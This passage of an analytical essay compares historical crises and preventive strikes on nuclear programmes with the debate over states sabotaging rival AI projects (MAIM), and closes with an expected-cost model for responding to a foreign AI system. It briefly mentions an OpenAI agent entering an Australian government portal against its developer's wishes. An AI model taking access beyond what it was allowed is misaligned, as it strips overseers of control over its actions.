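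The removal of the declared stockpile is the best-established result of Obama's decision. The decision also angered the French and Saudi governments, but its link to Russia's seizure of Crimea is weak, since Russia had strong reasons of its own to act after Ukraine's pro-Russian president fell in February 2014. Nobody can know whether a strike in 2013 would have deterred Assad for longer than the 2017 strike did. Obama's critics have a stronger case when they say he should have decided what he would do before he drew the red line.

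### Russian interference in 2016: waiting for the vote

Senior American officials learned from a newspaper in June 2016 that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network. They took it for ordinary spying. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, hardly any of them had considered that Russia might publish what it stole. In July, WikiLeaks released about 20,000 Democratic Party emails. The White House became fully engaged only after CIA director John Brennan brought it secret intelligence about Russia's campaign.

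Before the election on 8 November, officials warned Moscow privately, named Russia in public and helped the states protect their voting systems. They could also have expelled diplomats, imposed sanctions or retaliated in cyberspace, but did none of these before the vote. The Senate committee identified six constraints on their response, including uncertainty over how to treat WikiLeaks, which some officials considered a legitimate news outlet and others a hostile organisation.

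One constraint was the fear of seeming partisan. Obama was campaigning for Hillary Clinton almost daily, and her opponent, Donald Trump, was telling voters that the election was rigged. Officials worried that a public warning would look like help for Clinton and would also spread the distrust that Russia wanted to create. They therefore asked the leaders of both parties in Congress for a joint statement.

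In 2016, the Obama White House spent most of September trying to get congressional leaders to issue a joint statement on Russian interference in the election. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled that the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, warned officials to be careful not to be used. She took this to mean that the intelligence was being exaggerated or used for partisan ends. Senator Richard Burr, also a Republican, remembered McConnell asking whether a statement would itself add to doubts about the election. The letter that the leaders sent to state election officials on 28 September blamed unnamed "malefactors" and did not mention Russia. Avril Haines, a deputy national security adviser, said that the difficulty of getting the letter had led the White House to temper its response.

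Doubts about attribution caused further delay. Haines said officials wanted the evidence to be "absolutely solid" because they could not risk having to withdraw an accusation in the middle of a campaign. On 7 October the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security publicly blamed the Russian government for the stolen emails, but said they could not yet attribute the probing of state election systems to it. About half an hour after the statement came out, the Washington Post released a recording of Trump making crude remarks about women, and soon afterwards WikiLeaks published emails from Clinton's campaign chairman. The accusation got much less attention than officials had expected.

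Officials also feared provoking a worse attack. They did not know whether Russia could alter voter registers or vote totals, and Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, said they did not want to "poke the hornet's nest". Obama warned Russian president Vladimir Putin in person on 5 September and deliberately left the consequences vague. A written message a month later was more specific about economic damage. His advisers decided to prepare punishments but hold them back unless they saw further interference.

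Secrecy slowed the preparation. Rice at first limited the discussions to a handful of senior officials to protect the intelligence. The secretaries of state, defense and the treasury joined only in early September, though their departments would have to carry out many of the possible responses. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, had been working on options since June without knowing about this group, and his superiors told him to concentrate on defense and put the rest on hold.

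On 29 December Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on nine people and organisations. Allies influenced the choice of sanctions. The Treasury thought the remaining economic measures would significantly harm either the United States or its allies, especially in Europe. Rice said the government was trying to punish Russia "without losing the Europeans".

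Rice and Haines believed the warnings had kept Russia from doing more, but the Senate committee was less sure. Russian military hackers examined the websites of counties in three states in October, and days before the vote they sent more than 100 malicious emails to election officials and organisations in Florida. Russia also continued its covert social media campaign. It may still have refrained from something worse, such as changing voter registers, but the committee could not establish that.

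Senators who agreed about these facts drew different lessons from them. Five Republicans called the response inept and the warnings another red line that Obama had failed to enforce. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, blamed Republican leaders for refusing to acknowledge the interference in public, and Obama for telling so few members of Congress. He thought a warning to the public should not have depended on both parties' support, especially when one party stood to gain from the interference. The full committee recommended that governments keep response options ready and inform the public as soon as possible, even if the facts are incomplete.

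### Comparing the three decisions

| | Cuba, 1962 | Syria, 2013 | Russian interference, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Six days of private debate, then a concession that stayed officially secret for 25 years | Mostly public argument | Very small group; public accusation a month before the vote |
| Time | Days or weeks before the missiles were ready | No fixed deadline | A fixed election date |
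| Consultation | Allies heard the plan late; Washington did not consult Turkey about the trade | Britain, France, Arab states and Congress | Leaders of Congress and state officials; concern about Europe over sanctions |
| Prior public commitment | Clear warning six weeks earlier | Vague warning a year earlier | No specific public threat |

Secrecy helped Kennedy partly because he wanted to make a concession, which works better if critics never hear of it. In 2016 officials wanted to protect voters and election offices from manipulation, and secrecy hindered them because they could hardly do that without telling the people at risk. Kennedy also brought his secretaries of state and defense into the discussion on the first day.

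More time did not reliably lead to a better decision. Kennedy favoured an air strike at first but used his six days to move to a blockade. Officials in 2016 had more than three months and spent much of that time seeking agreement. In Syria, the delay allowed a settlement that nobody had planned, but it could as easily have ended in a defeat in Congress.

A leader who consults others may learn that he lacks support, which is useful to know but unwelcome if he has already made a threat. If Obama had consulted Congress and the British parliament before he mentioned a red line, he might have chosen different words. Kennedy avoided the problem by consulting few people, which he could do because his blockade did not depend on allied forces.

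Both presidents who had issued public warnings felt pressure to act on them, which is consistent with research on audience costs. But neither took the most forceful action his advisers had discussed, and each accepted a bargain instead. Waiting was easier in 2016 because there had been no public threat.

### How far the cases resemble a foreign AI deployment

The Cuban missile crisis is the closest parallel to a dispute over a hostile state's AI programme. The danger was growing but had not yet done any harm, and leaders had to decide before the missiles were ready. The blockade worked rather like export controls on chips, since it stopped further deliveries but left the existing equipment in place. Kennedy's pilots could photograph the missiles and later watch them leave. A government worried about AI would probably lack that advantage, because photographs of a data centre don't show what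 a model inside it can do or whether its owners have deleted it.

His secret bargain would also be harder to repeat with a private company. A government might quietly drop a fine in return for a safer product, but employees, investors or courts could expose the deal. If the model was open to the public, as Grok was, users would notice the change and ask what caused it. A secret promise between two governments about the AI companies they host is a closer parallel, and an ally that found out might react much as the Turks did.

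Syria is a useful comparison for a government that has announced a limit on what foreign AI systems may do. The limit may be vague, the first violations may be small, and voters may not want it enforced. A likely AI equivalent of the agreement on Syria's chemicals is a developer's promise to delete a dangerous model. Inspectors could weigh what Syria handed over but could not be sure it was everything, and a copy of a model would be easier to hide than tonnes of chemicals. The comparison is weakest on the scale and nature of the harm, because Assad deliberately killed hundreds of people in a morning and people could recognise the atrocity without a technical explanation.

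The 2016 case is the closest of the three to a hostile state's use of AI. The attack came through computers, the evidence was incomplete and partly secret, and officials first mistook it for something more ordinary. A foreign AI system that spread false stories during an election would put ministers in almost the same position, because their warnings might seem to help their own party. An independent body empowered to issue warnings could reduce that problem, much as Ofcom gave British ministers some distance from the dispute over Grok.

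But the 2016 interference was deliberate, and Obama could directly warn Putin, whom he held responsible. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal, the company didn't want it to continue and had no reason to deny what had happened. Fear of provoking Moscow did much to delay the American response, but a similar fear would have been a poor reason for Australia to wait.

### Hindsight and famous cases

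The Cuban crisis ended without a war partly through luck, so the outcome alone does not make Kennedy's decisions a model. American planners did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. On 27 October the commander of a Soviet submarine, harassed by American ships, reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. If he had fired, historians might now call the blockade reckless and the delay in offering a trade fatal.

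For years people also drew lessons from a false account of the crisis. When Sorensen edited Robert Kennedy's memoir for publication in 1969, he cut the passages about the missile trade. Readers could easily conclude that firmness alone had made Khrushchev give way. According to the National Security Archive, a Pentagon study reached wrong conclusions because it was written without knowledge of the trade. Anyone who used Cuba as a guide before the late 1980s probably learned to threaten, although the evidence also supported making an offer.

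The record of the other two crises also has gaps. Much of what we know about Obama's reasoning on Syria comes from interviews in which he and his former aides defended or criticised the decision. The Senate committee interviewed most of Obama's senior officials in the summer of 2017, many months after the events, and its published report has large redactions. Wyden pointed out that nobody had transcribed the briefings to congressional leaders, so their accounts of who refused what are hard to check.

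All three cases are American and famous, which makes them a poor sample. Crises usually become famous because they nearly ended in disaster or because people still argue about them. Disputes that officials settle with a phone call leave few records, as do dangers that a government ignored without consequences. Relying on famous crises therefore probably leads readers to overestimate how often such decisions are dramatic and how much they depend on one leader. The sample also leaves out smaller countries, although most governments facing a foreign AI system will have resources closer to Australia's than to America's.

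Leaders in these crises argued from history themselves. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, his brother John invoked Munich to criticize Adlai Stevenson, and British MPs voted on Syria with Iraq in mind. Yuen Foong Khong found in *Analogies at War* (1992) that American officials who compared Vietnam to the Korean War tended to keep the comparison even when a colleague pointed out important differences. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommend listing the similarities and differences before drawing any lesson. If an official compared an open-weight release to the missiles in Cuba, a major difference would be that Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles, whereas a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

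## Does attacking a foreign programme early work?

An early attack can delay a dangerous programme, but in Iraq it also made the government more determined to build a bomb. No government has openly bombed a foreign AI laboratory because of what it might develop, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that powerful states would threaten to sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects. Critics doubt that such threats would work and fear that they could start a war.

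### When governments have attacked nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and the early 2010s on which a state attacked nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars. The Allies needed several attempts to stop Germany getting heavy water from a plant in Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

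Leaders considered many other attacks and decided against them. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, but the US government was not interested.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) statistically compares the cases up to 2000, including attacks that leaders seriously considered. An attack was more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the target's government was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were very different. Fear of retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation had no apparent effect.

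Some leaders nevertheless gave fear of international condemnation as their reason for holding back. Indian officials, for example, worried about how the world would react to a raid on Pakistan. Such fear may affect close decisions but be too weak to show up across all the cases. The data also leave out any attack that leaders dismissed so quickly that nobody recorded it.

All the countries targeted in these attacks were non-democracies, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built or considered building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed Britain's nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. The record suggests that a government will hardly ever attack an ally's AI laboratory. It is a poor guide to how China might treat American laboratories, because it includes no case of an autocracy attacking a powerful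 democracy's nuclear programme.

### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes. International inspectors had access to it, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had been the main supplier of Iraq's nuclear programme, refused to help it afterwards.

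In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had to use a slower, more difficult method and managed the programme badly, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly describes Iraq's effort as far more focused and determined after the raid.

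Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might have built a bomb sooner with the reactor. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. But the secret programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to let inspectors in. The raid gained time, and Israel could not have known that a war would later end the programme.

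In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that it was part of a weapons programme, which was a weak basis for another war after the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

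Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007 and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and bulldozed the site. Because Israel did not boast, President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without openly accepting a humiliation. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. After civil war broke out in 2011, the Islamic State group took over much of the surrounding region, so the raid may have kept the group from capturing a reactor, a danger nobody foresaw in 2007.

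Syria's programme depended on a single site and foreign help, whereas Iraq had enough money and scientists to start again. The difference in publicity may also have mattered, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

### The attack on China that did not happen

President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using small nuclear weapons, according to Fuhrmann. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about working together against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

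Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance less than many feared. He also thought an attack would probably only delay the bomb. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

China built a fairly small arsenal and promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1972 an American president visited Beijing. These events make Johnson's decision not to attack look wise, though China's bomb also gave India a reason to develop its own. Johnson's advisers could not know how China would behave, but they asked how much the weapon would change as well as whether they could destroy it.

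### Iran since June 2025

Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the campaign and, near the end, gave warning before firing at an American base in Qatar. President Trump said the American bombs had "obliterated" the sites. US government estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran could fairly quickly enrich further for weapons.

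In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news media suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile attacks in 2024, so the 2025 attack is consistent with the finding that earlier violence makes such attacks more likely. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme across many sites, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild. The missing uranium supports part of that warning.

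On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck Israel and Gulf states that hosted American forces, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting. The attackers' aims went well beyond the nuclear programme, so the war is imperfect evidence of whether preventive attacks work. But the United States and Israel clearly did not think their 2025 attacks had solved the problem.

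| Decision | Reaction at home | Reaction among allies |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Osirak, 1981 | The opposition accuses Begin of electioneering; his party narrowly wins an election three weeks later | The United States joins a UN condemnation and delays deliveries of fighter aircraft |
| The United States leaves China's programme alone, 1964 | Johnson wins a landslide less than three weeks after the Chinese test | Taiwan wants an attack; Japan seeks and receives a promise of American nuclear protection |
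| Israel bombs Syria's reactor, 2007 | Censorship limits debate; a poll shows Olmert's approval up by about ten points | The United States, having refused to attack, does not object |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iran, 2025 | Most Jewish Israelis support Israel's campaign; more Americans oppose the US strikes than support them | The G7 affirms Israel's right to defend itself; several European governments urge a return to talks |
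| The two countries attack Iran again, 2026 | About a quarter of Americans approve in an early poll | Spain refuses the use of its bases; Britain at first refuses, then allows limited defensive use |

Israelis, who were closest to the danger, supported preventive attacks much more readily than Americans did. Allies tended to object more strongly when an attack exposed them to retaliation or higher oil prices. Washington's inaction against China's nuclear programme in 1964 worried two Asian allies, but it could reassure Japan by promising protection instead of going to war. The cases are too few to separate these influences from other factors, such as Johnson's large lead over his opponent before the Chinese test.

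### The claim that states will sabotage one another's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the idea of preventive attack to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI will provoke its rivals into sabotaging its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

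Their argument starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might quickly invent weapons against which other countries had no defence, or even find a way to overcome their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on that state's promise to behave well, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see what happened. A government that understood this would not make an open bid for dominance.

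Hendrycks and colleagues expect the most dangerous moment to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They want states to agree on a series of escalating responses, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Starting with the milder responses gives the other side a chance to stop.

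Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his estimate for each, assuming the United States is the leader and China its rival.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
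| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives the prediction about a 25 per cent chance of coming true. If each of his guesses were ten points higher, the chance would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent.

### How a threat could change the decision to race

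*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a game to describe the view it opposes, that a country should hurry to build AGI before its rivals. If two countries both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

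A threat of sabotage could change this calculation. Suppose a country racing alone gets 1 instead of 4 if its rival sabotages the project, and the chance of successful sabotage is p. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3p on average. If p is more than one third, this is less than the 3 the country would get by holding back. If the rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 50 per cent chance of then stopping it, p is 0.3 and racing is still slightly better, at 3.1.

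The sizes of these numbers are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything but their order. The example still shows why a threat can fail even if the rival is fairly good at both spying and sabotage. It also shows that restraint is fragile, because a country that believes its rival is already racing gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view behind the game. They doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, and they list preventive war among the catastrophes that racing could cause. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

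### Can a government see the project?

RAND published a reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr), in March 2025. Mazarr restates its main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

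In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that spying on rivals' technology is already part of intelligence agencies' job and that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would give everyone better information.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds this argument circular. MIRI is an American nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. A government must be able to see a forbidden project before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it, but the argument relies on that threat to let the government see the project. The government could threaten to attack something else until the rival agreed to inspections, but the rival would have good reason to resist what MIRI calls blackmail.

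Secrecy is another difficulty. Barnett and Scher point out that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. They think visibility is probably high now, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

Governments have made serious mistakes about foreign nuclear programmes. American bombers missed some Iraqi facilities in 1991 because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. In 1964 American satellites photographed China's test site, but analysts wrongly expected the first bomb to use plutonium. AI programmes are harder to observe, because the same chips in a data centre can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

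### Can rivals agree on what is intolerable?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion as an example of what states should not tolerate. MIRI objects that AI already helps researchers and will help them more with each new model. A company could give its systems slightly more independence every month, with no single change large enough to justify an attack. General progress in programming also tends to make a model better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. And developers can make a model much more capable after its main training, so a test during training may miss the danger.

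Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a limit, but deny that deterrence needs a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their limits through regular talks and, if those fail, through early, mild acts of sabotage.

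This answer is reasonable for an opponent who knows roughly where the limit is and wants to stay well away from it, but less convincing for AI companies that compete by getting as close to the limit as they can. A gradual increase in automated research may also be harder to recognise than an attack that takes down a power grid.

Nuclear technology offers clearer signs than AI does, such as how far a country enriches uranium, but governments still disagreed about what they meant. Iraq's Osirak reactor complied with the inspection rules, but Begin ordered its bombing because he distrusted Iraq's intentions. An agreed limit on AI would similarly do little good if a government expected its rival to break the agreement as soon as that became useful.

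### Can an attack come in time, and do enough?

Breakout time is the period between when others could recognise a dangerous project and when it succeeds. If it is very short, a government may have to attack on weak evidence or not at all. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis suggests in his MIRI critique that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that a very slow transition would also weaken MAIM, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to threaten anyone. MAIM works best if progress is fast enough to alarm rivals but still leaves them time to respond.

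Even a timely attack may only delay the project. MIRI argues that a developer could resume training from an earlier saved version, and that an attacker would struggle to reach hardware spread among many sites and operators. In exercises where American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, one participant saw the sabotage slow both sides but never stop either. There were only a few of these games, and the organisers had to guess how well sabotage would work.

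Rehman and colleagues add that the threat of attack may not give a determined state much reason to stop. The state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A threatened state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might choose safer methods of development if rivals reserved their most severe threats for the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning, other states would learn something about its intentions before deciding what to do next.

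Delaying a programme is worth more if someone uses the time gained, and a government that attacks without a plan for that time is relying on luck. The strike on Osirak delayed Iraq's route to plutonium, but Iraq spent the following years secretly pursuing an alternative. For AI, a year's delay might let governments negotiate inspections or let researchers find better ways to control advanced systems. It might also let the target move its project somewhere harder to attack.

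### Can the conflict stay limited?

Mazarr thinks the threat of attack is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. A state might also reach superintelligence first and use it to block the attack. He fears that each side would watch the other so closely and suspiciously that a mistake could start a war.

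Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose talks, inspections and gradual responses to reduce them. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that such threats are "unilateral and coercive". They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. This is a moral and strategic claim, but the legal test for self-defence is much stricter.

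Comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction can mislead, because MAIM relies on a state's readiness to strike first. In the Cold War neither superpower could gain by striking first, since the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledged this difference in September 2025 and said that American action against Iran's nuclear programme was a closer comparison. That comparison is less reassuring after the larger war of 2026, because an attack that looked limited in 2025 did not end the conflict.

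The nuclear cases offer little evidence that great powers could keep such a conflict limited. Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons when their facilities were attacked. Iraq fired missiles at the reactor site of nuclear-armed Israel in 1991, but they landed far from it. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had the bomb, but did not do so. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, so a physical attack by one on the other's data centres would have no close precedent.

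Secrecy might help, as it did in Syria, by making it easier for the target not to respond publicly. Hendrycks and Khoja think that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it cannot identify the saboteur. But a mild attack cannot serve as a warning from China if the United States does not know that China carried it out. American officials might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault or blame Russia. A saboteur therefore has to choose between sending a clear warning and making it easy for the target to stay quiet.

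Domestic politics could make it easier or harder for a president to slow down AI development. Delaney thinks most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world through AI, but opponents might still call a slowdown surrender. The president could partly avoid the charge by saying that America paused because of its own safety concerns, much as other leaders have explained a retreat by pointing to new information.

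### Whether to leave data centres exposed

Supporters and critics of MAIM give nearly opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, because hidden and heavily defended projects could cause panic. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. He also recommends better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and stronger public services and networks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it.

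Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. He expects it to arrive through many small steps, and to help much more in some fields than in others. New weapons would still need testing and factories. If he is right, there may never be a moment when an attack is necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could ever close. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also criticise their proposal and question whether one country could get so far ahead.

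The nuclear cases don't settle this question. China's bomb changed the world less than Kennedy had feared, which is a reason to distrust predictions of immediate disaster. But an AI system might help design a better one, which a bomb cannot do. Mazarr also concedes that a government might attack because it expected a sudden loss of power, even if that expectation was wrong.

### After release, there may be nothing left to attack

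All these plans target a project still in development. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a published or stolen model can spread to many countries within hours. Attacking the original data centre would not stop those copies.

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Iran, North Korea and Libya designs and parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. His customers still needed factories, uranium and years of work, which gave other governments time to intervene. By contrast, someone with a stolen AI model may need only suitable computers and a little skill to start using it.

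An attack on a project in development could also cause the release it was meant to prevent. A threatened developer might make extra copies of the model, move them abroad or publish the model so that nobody could take it away. The nearest precedent is Iraq, which made its nuclear programme secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

MIRI would therefore place the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can observe these more easily than a model's abilities, and would have longer to act. But such a limit would also hold back medical research and ordinary business software, and officials enforcing it would have to threaten people whose project might never become dangerous.

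The earlier a government attacks, the harder it is to win political support. An attack is most likely to stop a system before it exists, but at that point no one has been harmed and the evidence is a forecast. Bush faced a similar problem over Syria, even with photographs of the reactor. A leader could much more easily win over voters and allies after a system had harmed people in several countries, but by then an attack might come too late.

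## How can the costs be weighed against one another?

A government deciding whether to act against a foreign AI system must weigh possible harm to its citizens against lost votes and lost trust among allies, usually without knowing whether the danger is real. It can estimate the losses from each option if the danger is real and if it is not, then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is. Leaders may not decide this way. In *Applied Decision Analysis* (2005), the political scientist Alex Mintz argues that they first discard any option that would badly damage them politically at home, and only then compare the others.

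### A simple comparison

Let p be the probability that the danger is real and the government has blamed the right party. An option's expected cost is p times its total cost if both are true, plus (1 − p) times its total cost if either is false. Each total cost is the sum of the direct harm, the support the government loses at home and the trust it loses among allies.

Suppose intelligence officers suspect that an AI service run from another country is about to attack hospitals at home and in several allied countries. The government could stand aside. It could agree a joint restriction with its allies to block the service and stop selling chips to its operator. Or it could carry out a cyber disruption alone, disabling the operator's servers without telling its allies first. The table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

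| | Direct harm | Cost at home | Cost among allies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If the danger is real** | | | | |
| Standing aside | 100 | 20 | 20 | 140 |
| Joint restriction | 50 | 5 | 2 | 57 |
| Disruption alone | 20 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| **If it is not** | | | | |
| Standing aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint restriction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Disruption alone | 40 | 15 | 25 | 80 |

If the danger is real, standing aside lets the attack go ahead, and voters and allies blame the government. Disruption prevents most of the harm, although allies resent learning of it only afterwards. If the suspicion is wrong, restriction deprives some businesses of a useful service, while disruption damages an innocent company and may bring retaliation.

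The expected cost of standing aside is 140p. For the joint restriction it is 57p + 12(1 − p), or 12 + 45p. For disruption it is 35p + 80(1 − p), or 80 − 45p.

| p | Standing aside | Joint restriction | Disruption alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 16.5 | 75.5 | Standing aside |
| 20% | 28 | 21 | 71 | Joint restriction |
| 50% | 70 | 34.5 | 57.5 | Joint restriction |
| 80% | 112 | 48 | 44 | Disruption |
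| 90% | 126 | 52.5 | 39.5 | Disruption |

Standing aside has the lowest expected loss if p is below about 13 per cent, the joint restriction does if p is between about 13 and 76 per cent, and disruption does if p is higher. The restriction is worthwhile even at fairly low odds because it saves 83 units if the danger is real and wastes only 12 if it is not. Moving from the restriction to disruption saves another 22 units if the danger is real but wastes another 68 if it is not, so the government needs to be much surer that the danger is real before choosing disruption.

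Ministers don't need an exact figure for p. If one intelligence agency estimates it at 30 per cent and another at 60, ministers can adopt the restriction without deciding which estimate is right. They would have to decide if the estimates were 60 and 90 per cent.

If the government ignored its allies' reactions, disruption would become the lowest-cost option at 60 per cent instead of 76, while the lower threshold would hardly move. In this example, concern for allies is mainly a reason not to act alone on weak evidence. The common argument that a government must act to keep its allies' trust applies only to the 20 units assigned to standing aside when the danger is real.

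The probability p depends on both whether an attack is coming and whether the government has identified the right culprit. A government might be 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming and, if one is, 75 per cent sure that it has the right culprit, which makes p 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent is split evenly between a false alarm and a real attack by somebody else. None of the three options stops the harm from an attack by somebody else, so that harm adds the same amount to the cost of each option and doesn't change their order, but the hospitals still need protection.

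### When better evidence is worth the wait

At p = 50 per cent, the government's best option without further evidence is the joint restriction, at an expected cost of 34.5. If it could learn whether the danger was real before choosing, it would use disruption against a real danger, at a cost of 35, and otherwise stand aside, at no cost. The expected cost would then be 17.5, a saving of 17 units. Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than that.

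Suppose a real attack did 4 more units of harm for every day of delay. With a 50 per cent chance that the attack is real, each day of waiting would add 2 units of harm on average. The government could then justify waiting up to about eight days for certainty.

Investigators are seldom certain, and an uncertain answer can be worth little. If their conclusion is right 70 per cent of the time, it moves p from 50 per cent to either 70 or 30. The joint restriction is the best option at both, so the investigation does not change the decision and is not worth any delay. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time saves 2 units, which one day's delay would cancel out, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time saves nearly 8. Evidence is most valuable when p is near the 76 per cent threshold, where a mistake in either direction is serious.

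A government can also adopt the restriction while it investigates, then lift or strengthen it later. The calculation treats the first choice as final, so it understates the advantage of measures that ministers can easily reverse.

### Do leaders rule options out before comparing them?

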